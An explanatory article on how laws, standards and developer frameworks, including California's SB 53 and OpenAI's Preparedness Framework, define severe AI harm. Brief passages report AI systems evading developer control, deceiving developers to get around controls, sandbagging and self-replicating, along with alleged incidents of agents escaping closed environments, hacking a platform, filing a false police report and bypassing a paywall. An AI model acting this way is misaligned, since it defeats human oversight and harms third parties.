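# Which harms of AI systems count as severe: present harms and possible catastrophes compared

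## How the severity of a harm is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems harm people in many ways. A self-driving car has killed a pedestrian, fraudsters have used a deepfake to steal several hundred thousand dollars from a British firm, and hiring software has discriminated against applicants. Researchers and governments also fear harms that have not happened yet, such as an epidemic started with a weapon that an AI model helped to design. Laws, company policies and expert surveys sort these harms by severity, since neither a government nor a developer (the organisation that builds a model) can deal with everything at once. The sorting matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The developer may have to act before release if a harm counts as severe, but may have no special duty otherwise.

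How severe a harm looks depends partly on the rules used to measure it. Some rules count only deaths and financial losses. Others grade discrimination or damage to democracy on the same scale as deaths. Human rights bodies mainly consider how badly people suffer and whether the harm can be put right.

### Harm, severity, probability and risk

Part of the vocabulary comes from *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It defines an AI harm by four elements: an entity that suffers (a person, a company, a place), a harm or a reasonable chance of one, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm would not have happened without it. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall, which the paper does not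 count as an AI harm, although the train ran on AI, because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. It does count the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because the AI model in a self-driving Uber struggled to recognise jaywalkers as pedestrians. A harm also counts when the system works as its user intends, as when someone makes deepfake pornography of a real person.

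Hoffmann and Frase distinguish harm events, in which harm has occurred, from harm issues, in which it has not occurred but reasonably could. Suppose a self-driving car fails to see a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car injures a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near-miss, which is a special case of a harm issue. If the junction is empty, the fault is still a harm issue because the next junction may be busy.

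*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, using "harm" for damage that has happened and "risk" for damage that might. The United Nations guide to the human rights duties of companies also distinguishes actual from potential impacts. A company must remedy an actual impact and prevent or at least reduce a potential one.

Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, regardless of how likely it is. Risk combines severity with probability, most simply by multiplying them. If an outcome has probability p and would cause a loss of L, the expected loss is p × L. If several outcomes are possible, the expected loss is the sum of these products. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood-weighted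 impact and to spread their effort in proportion to expected harm.

A harm that has already happened has a probability of 1, so its size needs no discounting, but whether and how often it will happen again is uncertain. Comparisons between present harms and possible catastrophes easily go wrong, partly because people tend to quote a measured loss for the present harm and the size of the worst case for the catastrophe, without saying that the second figure still needs to be multiplied by a probability.

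### What a severity judgement can count

The most obvious measure is the damage to each victim, but the same loss does not hurt everyone equally. Losing $1,000 to theft may annoy one household and leave another unable to pay rent. Another measure is the number of victims, either as a count or as a share of some group, and the two can lead to different judgments of severity. A system that wrongly refuses benefits to 5,000 people may affect a tiny part of a country's population but most of one town's poorest residents.

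Severity also depends on how long a harm lasts and whether it can be reversed. A one-hour outage may affect as many people as false entries that stay in police files for twenty years, but the harm from the outage is much shorter. An employer can reinstate a worker and a bank can refund a payment, but death is irreversible.

Finally, a measure may consider whether the damage came from one event. Some rules have a single-incident condition, meaning that only the harm from one event counts. This excludes diffuse harm, which consists of many separate losses spread over people and time, however large the total. The same can happen without an explicit condition if the measurer rates each incident separately. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* does this for the severity of cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI going wrong. MIT warns that the ratings do not capture harms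 that build up over many events, such as the displacement of workers. Adding losses together requires a rule about which ones belong together. Under the European Union's rules on IT failures at financial firms, for example, firms aggregate related incidents that share a root cause.

People who agree on what to count still disagree about how much of it there is. Hoffmann and Frase divide harm into tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify, such as injury, financial loss or damage to property, and intangible harm, such as bias, violations of privacy or damage to democratic norms. When CSET's staff worked through about 100 incidents, they agreed most consistently about deaths and more often disagreed about whether an intangible harm had occurred. In one case, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and it is arguable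 whether the supporters or the referee suffered a harm or only an annoyance.

Vei and colleagues cite earlier work which found that curators of the AI Incident Database often gave the same incident different severity ratings because the reports were incomplete.

### A threshold in deaths or dollars

A severity threshold is a stated amount of harm above which special duties apply. California's law on frontier models sets the threshold at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage in one incident. The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues defined "catastrophic" as more than 1 million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to rights and institutions. The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their own.

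Such a line has the advantage that outsiders can check whether a harm crosses it. Courts, insurers and coroners already count deaths and dollar losses, and CSET's annotators found these harms the easiest to agree on. A line also gives a yes-or-no answer, which a law needs in order to impose a duty.

A threshold set in casualties or dollars leaves out harms that can't be measured in either, unless the drafters write them in separately. It also makes a small difference in damage look like a difference in kind. When a threshold can be met by either casualties or financial loss, it implies a ratio between the two, whether or not anyone intended one. California's threshold is 50 casualties or $1 billion, which works out to $20 million per casualty. The Delphi study's is a million deaths or $100 billion, which works out to $100,000 per death. Relative to the loss of life, a financial loss must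 therefore be much larger to qualify in California than in the Delphi study, though nobody proposed either figure as the price of a life.

Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after pilot tests showed it was too low. Estimates already put the yearly damage from some existing risks above $10 billion (they cite a study of cybercrime), and work on global catastrophes tends to start at $100 billion or more. The change is reasonable if "catastrophic" is to mean something out of the ordinary. It also shows that a large existing harm can lead researchers to raise a threshold. The harm in this case is diffuse, since the yearly cost of cybercrime is the sum of a great many separate attacks.

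### A graded rubric

A severity rubric is a table that rates different kinds of harm on the same set of levels. The Delphi study's rubric has five levels and ten kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues adapted it from the CSET framework and from a scale by the researcher Simon Mylius. CSET supplied kinds of harm but no levels, because Hoffmann and Frase had left severity and spread to later work. Mylius's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) describes a tool in which a language model reads the reports in the AI Incident Database and rates the harm in each on a similar scale. MIT's tracker grew out of that work and now covers 13 kinds of harm, including psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children.

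Four of the ten columns of the Delphi rubric, in shortened form, look like this:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or noticeable bias | None, or minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
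| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Systematic voter suppression, weakened democratic institutions |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression, up to conditions like apartheid | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide | Collapse of democracy worldwide, or authoritarian rule that nobody can dislodge |

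The rubric puts discrimination and election interference on the same scale as deaths, which a threshold in deaths or dollars cannot do. This means that harms in the same row are treated as roughly equal in severity. Level 2, for example, includes systemic discrimination, a loss of at most $1 million, and non-fatal injuries. Someone who thinks this level is too low for discrimination will think every ranking based on the table undervalues it, because the levels are set before any expert gives an opinion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the entries in a row may not be equivalent.

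The money column has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, because the catastrophic threshold was raised but the level below it was not extended. Each of the three middle levels also spans a hundredfold range, so losses of $150 million and $9 billion get the same grade.

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asked experts to spread 100 points over five levels of harm according to how likely a given risk was to cause each level over five years. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level that applied. A risk that is severe for one kind of harm and negligible for the other nine therefore gets the same grade as a risk that is severe for all ten. The question did not require the harm to come from a single incident, so an expert could reach a high level by picturing one disaster or by adding up five years of smaller losses.

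The level numbers are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 3 by an unspecified amount. Vei and colleagues defend such scales by arguing that exact severity scores are often arbitrary and that noisy data distort a ranking less than a set of precise numbers. Averaging the levels is a problem because it assumes that every step is equally large.

### Scale, scope and whether anyone can undo the harm

Human rights bodies measure severity by the effect on the people harmed. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set out the responsibilities of states and companies to people whose rights business activity may damage. Under the official commentary on Principle 14, reprinted in Shift's *Pillar 2*, companies judge the severity of impacts by their "scale, scope and irremediable character".

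The United Nations' guide to the principles defines scale as the gravity of the impact, scope as the number of people it affects now or will affect later, and irremediability as any limit on restoring those people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before. Money counts as a remedy only to the extent that it achieves this. An impact can be severe on one of these grounds alone, so an injury that ruins one person's life may qualify even if it affects nobody else. The guide also rules out any equivalent of carbon offsetting, so a company cannot cancel a harm to one right with a benefit elsewhere.

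Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address all its impacts at once should start with those that are most severe or that delay would make irremediable. For example, a worker who was unfairly dismissed and has waited a long time for a remedy may have moved away to find another job, and reinstatement would no longer repair much. The principle sets only the order of work, and the company remains answerable for the lesser harms.

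The United Nations guide departs from the expected-loss approach on probability. It accepts that standard risk management treats probability as a primary factor alongside severity, yet it says that severity must dominate and that a low probability cannot by itself justify giving a severe impact lower priority. The case for this is strongest where the victims never agreed to the risk and nobody can repair the damage afterwards. But the guide sets no probability below which a company may stop giving a severe harm priority. Read literally, the principle could rank a one-in-a-billion chance of a death ahead of a near-certain lesser injury.

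The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states separate from the European Union, has applied the same ideas to AI. Its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is non-binding guidance for assessing how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Like the UN text, it bases severity on scale, scope and reversibility, and treats probability as a separate variable. But its definition of scope is broader and includes the time frame of the impact, the vulnerability of the people affected, and the share of a group that the system harms. Assessors should also look for cumulative effects, including those that arise when several systems with similar functions operate side by side, so that a diffuse harm can be counted in full.

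The Council of Europe lets national authorities and project teams decide how to combine HUDERIA's variables, whether by calculation, a risk matrix or written rules. It suggests that they consider both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many when assessing human rights, and wide and long-lasting effects when assessing democracy and the rule of law. Under HUDERIA, teams deciding what to address first weigh relative probability along with severity, so an unlikely harm can be ranked lower more easily than under the UN guide.

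### Two losses of $1 billion

Suppose one use of AI is certain to cost a million people $1,000 each, for a total loss of $1 billion. Another use has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion loss and a 99% chance of causing none. Its expected loss is 0.01 × $100 billion, which is also $1 billion.

A certain loss of $1 billion and a 1% chance of losing $100 billion have the same expected loss, so an organisation that follows this rule should put the same effort into preventing either. The rule is easiest to defend when there are many independent risks and someone who can absorb the losses in bad years. With 100 independent risks of the second kind, the expected total is $100 billion, the same as from 100 certain losses of the first kind, but there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 events happens. An insurer with large enough reserves may be indifferent between the two sets of losses, but a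 country that could not recover from a single $100 billion event has reason not to be.

None of the three measures of severity includes probability, so none has to agree with the expected-loss result.

With a threshold of $100 billion, the unlikely event qualifies as severe but the certain loss of $1 billion does not. With a threshold of $500 million, both qualify. The certain loss may still be excluded, however, if the harm must come from a single incident. If a faulty banking system takes $1,000 from each of a million accounts overnight, that is one incident of $1 billion, which qualifies. If a million people each lose $1,000 to separate scams over a year, the total is the same, but no single incident exceeds $1,000, so the loss does not qualify.

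On the Delphi rubric, the certain loss is severe (level 4) and the possible event is catastrophic (level 5). Saeri and colleagues report two figures that take probability into account, and these rank the losses in opposite orders. The certain loss has all 100 points on level 4, so its mean severity is 4. The possible event has 99 points on level 1 and one point on level 5, so its mean is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04. The certain loss is far worse by mean severity, but the possible event is worse by the probability of catastrophe, at 1% against 0%. The means differ this much because each step up the scale stands for a loss about a hundred times as large, but the average counts it as one point. The $100 billion event would need a probability of 75% instead of 1% to match the certain loss on mean severity. If each victim's loss is rated separately, each loss of $1,000 is negligible.

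The human rights tests cannot compare the two harms from their totals alone. The UN principles define an impact as something that reduces a person's ability to enjoy their rights, so a company would need to know who bears the loss. For a million people with savings, losing $1,000 each is a modest harm of very wide scope, and a refund largely repairs it. If some people lose their homes because they lack that money, the scale of the harm is greater for them, and a refund two years later may not repair it. The $100 billion loss might be a fall in share prices that wealthy investors absorb, or it might involve hospitals losing power and patients dying. In the second case, the UN guide calls for the company to treat the event as a priority despite its 1% probability. Under HUDERIA, the low probability could reduce the event's priority, by an amount that depends on the formula the assessors chose.

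## California's line: more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in one incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), ties legal duties to a severity threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to a client note from the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States.

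The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Nearly all of these duties concern what the act calls catastrophic risk.

### The definition, clause by clause

The full wording is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an online collection of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

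- gives expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The words "foreseeable and material" make probability part of the definition, but the act doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. Two developers could agree that a model has a one in 10,000 chance of helping to start an epidemic but disagree about whether that risk is material.

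The casualty test is met when more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, so 51 serious injuries are enough even if nobody dies. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) shortens this to "more than 50 deaths", which makes the threshold look higher than it is. The act has a separate test for property damage, and nothing in it lets a developer or court combine the two. An incident with 40 serious injuries and $900 million of damage meets neither test. Damage to tangible or intangible property counts, but a fall in the value of shares does not.

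A material contribution from the model is enough, even if the harm has other causes. That contribution can come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, so an accident inside the company can qualify before the model is released.

Under the act, help with a biological weapon counts even if a person directs every step, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used a frontier model to write malicious code but chose the targets and launched the attack himself, $2 billion of damage would not count unless the model had also evaded human control.

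Three exclusions narrow the definition further. The first covers information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source, such as a textbook, that is not another foundation model (the act's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). The second covers lawful activity of the federal government. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

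### What the single-incident condition rules out

The act does not define "incident". Suppose a model acting alone breaks into 20 companies over six months and costs each $60 million, for a total of $1.2 billion. The developer could argue that these were 20 separate incidents, each far below the $1 billion threshold. A prosecutor could reply that the break-ins were a single incident because the same model carried them out as part of one plan.

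The drafting history helps the developer. A version of SB 53 from July 2025 covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which fits the 20 break-ins well. Lawmakers later removed everything after "incident", and a court may infer that they meant to exclude linked events.

Many present harms would fall outside the definition even without the single-incident condition. If a faulty update made a hiring model reject a million qualified applicants overnight, the harm would come from one incident, but the definition's list of conduct does not include unfair rejection. Fraud is less clearly excluded, because the list includes theft by false pretence.

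### How the numbers moved

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill that Newsom had vetoed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The earlier bill used the term "critical harm" and did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". In 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the models the bill targeted as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

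| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 draft, 8 July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties" | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Financial damage | At least $500 million, for some kinds of harm | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Linked events | Includes a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure | Includes a scheme or course of conduct | Single incident only |
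| Human-led cyberattacks | Count if the model gave precise instructions | Count if the model assisted | Do not count |
| Harms not on the list | Other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity | None | None |

The casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50 during 2025, which widened the definition to include incidents with 51 to 100 casualties. Most of the other changes narrowed the definition, and they probably matter more. For example, the new wording on cyberattacks excludes every attack that a person directs, whatever the damage.

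The legislative record explains why the threshold is high but not why it is 50 casualties. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, states that the threshold "creates a regime in which only the most dire situations are captured". For the list of conduct, the committee relied on experts Newsom had convened after the veto. They had advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from earlier technology such as search engines. The committee wrote that a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could guide them through making a new one.

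The committee's July amendments lowered the threshold from 100 casualties to 50, but its commentary does not mention the change. In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported in a second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), that lawmakers had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. It listed tighter definitions among the concessions but did not explain why "scheme, or course of conduct" was removed. Neither analysis bases the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion on evidence about past disasters.

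The numbers may nonetheless stay in place for a long time. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation each year, but SB 53 does not, so the $1 billion threshold will slowly fall in real terms. The act requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI has also adopted California's numbers for its definition of severe harm.

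### What a developer must do before release

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the company's capability thresholds (levels of ability that trigger safeguards), its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, and how it reviews all of these when deciding whether to release a model. The company must review the framework at least once a year, update it if needed, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

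By the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and release date. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

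The act does not prohibit the release of dangerous models. SB 1047 would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The milder July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required a company to explain why it was releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk, but the enacted version dropped that requirement.

A developer's own promises can still bind it. If its framework rules out releasing a model above some threshold, releasing such a model breaks the law. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. The company could also rewrite the framework before releasing the model. The law's effect therefore depends largely on what companies choose to promise and how the public reacts if they withdraw a promise.

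Developers must report some incidents that fall below this threshold. If a developer loses control of a model and one person is injured, it must tell the state within 15 days, and if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They have to report property damage alone only if it is part of a catastrophe.

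Several recent incidents fall below these thresholds. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations allege that hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from closed environments at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked an outside platform. They also cite a model that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and another that bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. Neither act directly injures anyone, so a developer would have to report it only if the deception clause applied. The organisations are suing five AI developers under California's general unfair competition law. In the same month the state sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of misleading and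 endangering the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards.

### The case for a narrow definition, and the complaint against it

Supporters of a narrow definition can point out that other harms already have their own laws. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and bills focus on harms such as bias and discrimination. SB 53 leaves duties under other laws intact and overrides local rules only on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk. The bill's sponsors told the Senate that companies were managing the most severe risks themselves, with no duty to tell the public how or to report serious incidents.

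Another argument for a short list of harms is practical. A developer can test before release whether a model helps people make weapons, but whether it discriminates in hiring depends partly on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A short list also keeps the burden low, which helped the bill win industry support. Anthropic, a frontier developer, backed the bill partly because it would formalise what the company and several of its rivals already did.

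The complaint is that the act leaves out harms that are already happening, because its definition doesn't cover bias, misinformation or privacy. The Assembly committee named deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and worker displacement as risks with real-world effects, and called widespread harm by malicious actors and loss of human control "less-established". It also warned that persuasive chatbots could undermine democratic institutions. Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for ignoring whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and the same objection applies to the act he signed.

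The act's own rationale strengthens the complaint. Lawmakers chose transparency because developers know more about their models than outsiders do, and this applies to bias as well as to weapons. A rejected job applicant may never learn that a model was involved, while the developer may have measured the model's bias before release. This is a good reason to make developers publish such tests, but a weaker reason to change the catastrophe threshold, because most discrimination would still fall outside a count of deaths or dollars.

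The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected that the act should apply based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, since small developers can also build dangerous models. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

### New York's law and the federal proposals

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) was at first stricter than California's law but ended up close to it. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Her first proposed changes nearly copied SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered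 down AI regs* (2025). She signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendments lowered the penalties and introduced the same $500 million revenue test, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that they also aligned some key definitions with California's. New York remains stricter on reporting, with a 72-hour deadline that Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* advises developers to prepare for. New York also gives its financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce rules, so the state can adjust its requirements without a new statute.

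Federal law could preempt both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but the order does not repeal those laws. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

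Senate negotiators have discussed going further than California. A September draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, a power that SB 53 does not give California.

None of these measures appears to have displaced either state's law as of early December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the differing state rules to remain after November's midterm elections and treat a federal standard as a possibility in the new Congress.

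## OpenAI's five criteria for severe harm and the tests of other developers

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a threshold for severe harm before California did, and OpenAI's was much higher. OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide which abilities of its models need special safeguards. Under version 2, dated 15 April 2025, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

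If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's thresholds are about 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times for money. That works out to $100 million per casualty, compared with $20 million in California. OpenAI's money test is broader in one respect, because "economic damage" can include lost wages or output as well as property. The definition also doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so a diffuse harm could in principle qualify.

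OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used the same dollar figure but was vaguer about the number of people, referring only to severe harm to, or the death of, "many individuals". In version 2, OpenAI says that it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

### The five criteria

Severity alone does not put a risk on OpenAI's list. The company tracks an ability, meaning that it tests for it before each major release and prepares safeguards, if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

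- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests of a model's abilities can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** at least one plausible scenario ends in severe harm as OpenAI defines it.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator using the tools of, say, 2021.
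- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the severe harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or the harm is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Only one of the five criteria concerns the size of the harm. Whether a risk is measurable depends on the state of testing, and whether it is new depends on what AI adds to older tools, which is similar to the marginal risk test that Newsom's experts recommended to California's lawmakers. Under the UN Guiding Principles, an impact can be severe solely because it is irremediable, whereas OpenAI requires a risk to meet all five criteria. OpenAI sets no minimum probability, so a path to disaster can count as plausible even if it is very unlikely.

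Three groups of abilities met the criteria in 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research, including research on the model itself. OpenAI put five other abilities on a second list for further study: acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming in tests, surviving and self-replicating without help, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons.

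The measurability criterion can keep a harm off the main list if a company cannot test for it, however many people the harm would kill. A nuclear weapon could easily kill thousands of people, but OpenAI has no capability threshold for nuclear weapons. It argues that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, and it also points to physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about these weapons.

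### What the High and Critical levels require

Each tracked category has two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it could open a new kind of route with no ready precedent. The thresholds, in shortened form, are:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention |
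| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or achieves a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

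A company can test for these abilities before anyone has been hurt. But the thresholds include no measure of deaths or financial losses. OpenAI links the abilities to severe harm through its threat models, which describe how someone might use an ability or how a model might misuse it on its own.

Before OpenAI deploys a model at the High capability level, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It must also protect the model against theft during development. OpenAI can meet the first requirement by showing that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. A model with High cyber capability also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. For self-improvement, the specific guidelines at the High level call only for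 security controls, as the blog AI Lab Watch noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In 2025 the company had not yet worked out what these safeguards should be, and it promised to halt further development of any model that reached this level until it had. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity.

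Before a release, automated tests give a first indication of whether a model has crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, can ask for deeper tests by experts, and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board may reverse that decision.

The 2023 version allowed the release only of models with a risk score of "medium" or below, but the score described a model after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards brought the score down. The change was therefore smaller than it sounds in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), which reported a new willingness to release high-risk models if the company had taken steps to reduce the danger. The testing method changed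 more. OpenAI used to repeat its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, but it now calls that approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately.

A more serious weakening is that OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Goldman and Kahn quote a LinkedIn message in which Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, argued that competitive pressure, not safety, governs OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI argues that its own safeguards prevent less harm once the same ability is available elsewhere. That may be true, but the harm is no less severe, and this reasoning lets a company use weaker safeguards for the same ability just because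 another company was careless.

### Four harms put through the criteria

OpenAI has published its decisions to track biological weapons and not to track persuasion. The table's results for biased hiring and mass fraud follow from the wording of the criteria. Strictly, the first criterion requires a plausible path to *severe* harm, so any harm that fails on severity also fails the first criterion. To keep plausibility and severity separate, the first row shows only whether AI could plausibly cause the harm at all.

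| Criterion | AI-assisted pathogen | Biased hiring | Mass fraud | Election disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes | Yes | In part | In part |
| Severe | Yes | Almost certainly not | Possibly, if losses are added up | Not directly |
| Net new | Yes, if novices could not do it before | Arguable | Yes, if AI makes it much cheaper or larger | Yes, on the same condition |
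| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Mostly not | Probably not | Arguably yes |
| Result | Passes | Fails on severity | Fails on speed and remedy | Fails on severity |

**An AI-assisted pathogen** fits the criteria best. A model might help someone with basic training produce a dangerous virus. OpenAI tests for this by asking models for sensitive information on five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. It estimates that a new agent as lethal and contagious as the worst known ones could cause millions of deaths. The harm is net new if the person could not have made the virus with the tools of 2021. An epidemic takes weeks or months to spread, so it is not instantaneous, but it meets the last criterion because the dead cannot be brought back and society has few defences against a new agent.

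Most of the evidence for this is about what models can do. Even if a model answers every laboratory question correctly, its user may still fail to grow, store or spread the virus. OpenAI accepts this uncertainty and argues that a company may need strong safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

**Biased hiring** does well on measurability, since a tester can submit matching applications that differ only in a name and compare the results, but it fails on severity. Rejection does not kill or gravely injure an applicant, so the harm could qualify only through economic damage. If each victim lost $10,000 in wages, it would take 20 million victims to reach $200 billion. Even that overstates the economic damage, because someone else usually gets the job and the wages. The definition does not count the unfairness itself, or that the same group may lose repeatedly. Under the Delphi rubric,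 by contrast, the harm could count as substantial or worse without any financial estimate.

Hiring discrimination is not new, although one model used by thousands of employers might produce it on a scale that was impossible before. The last criterion is also hard to meet, because employers can correct a system and compensate applicants. In practice, however, applicants who never learn why they were rejected cannot ask for compensation. But even if hiring discrimination met these criteria, it would not qualify as severe harm, because it is not large enough.

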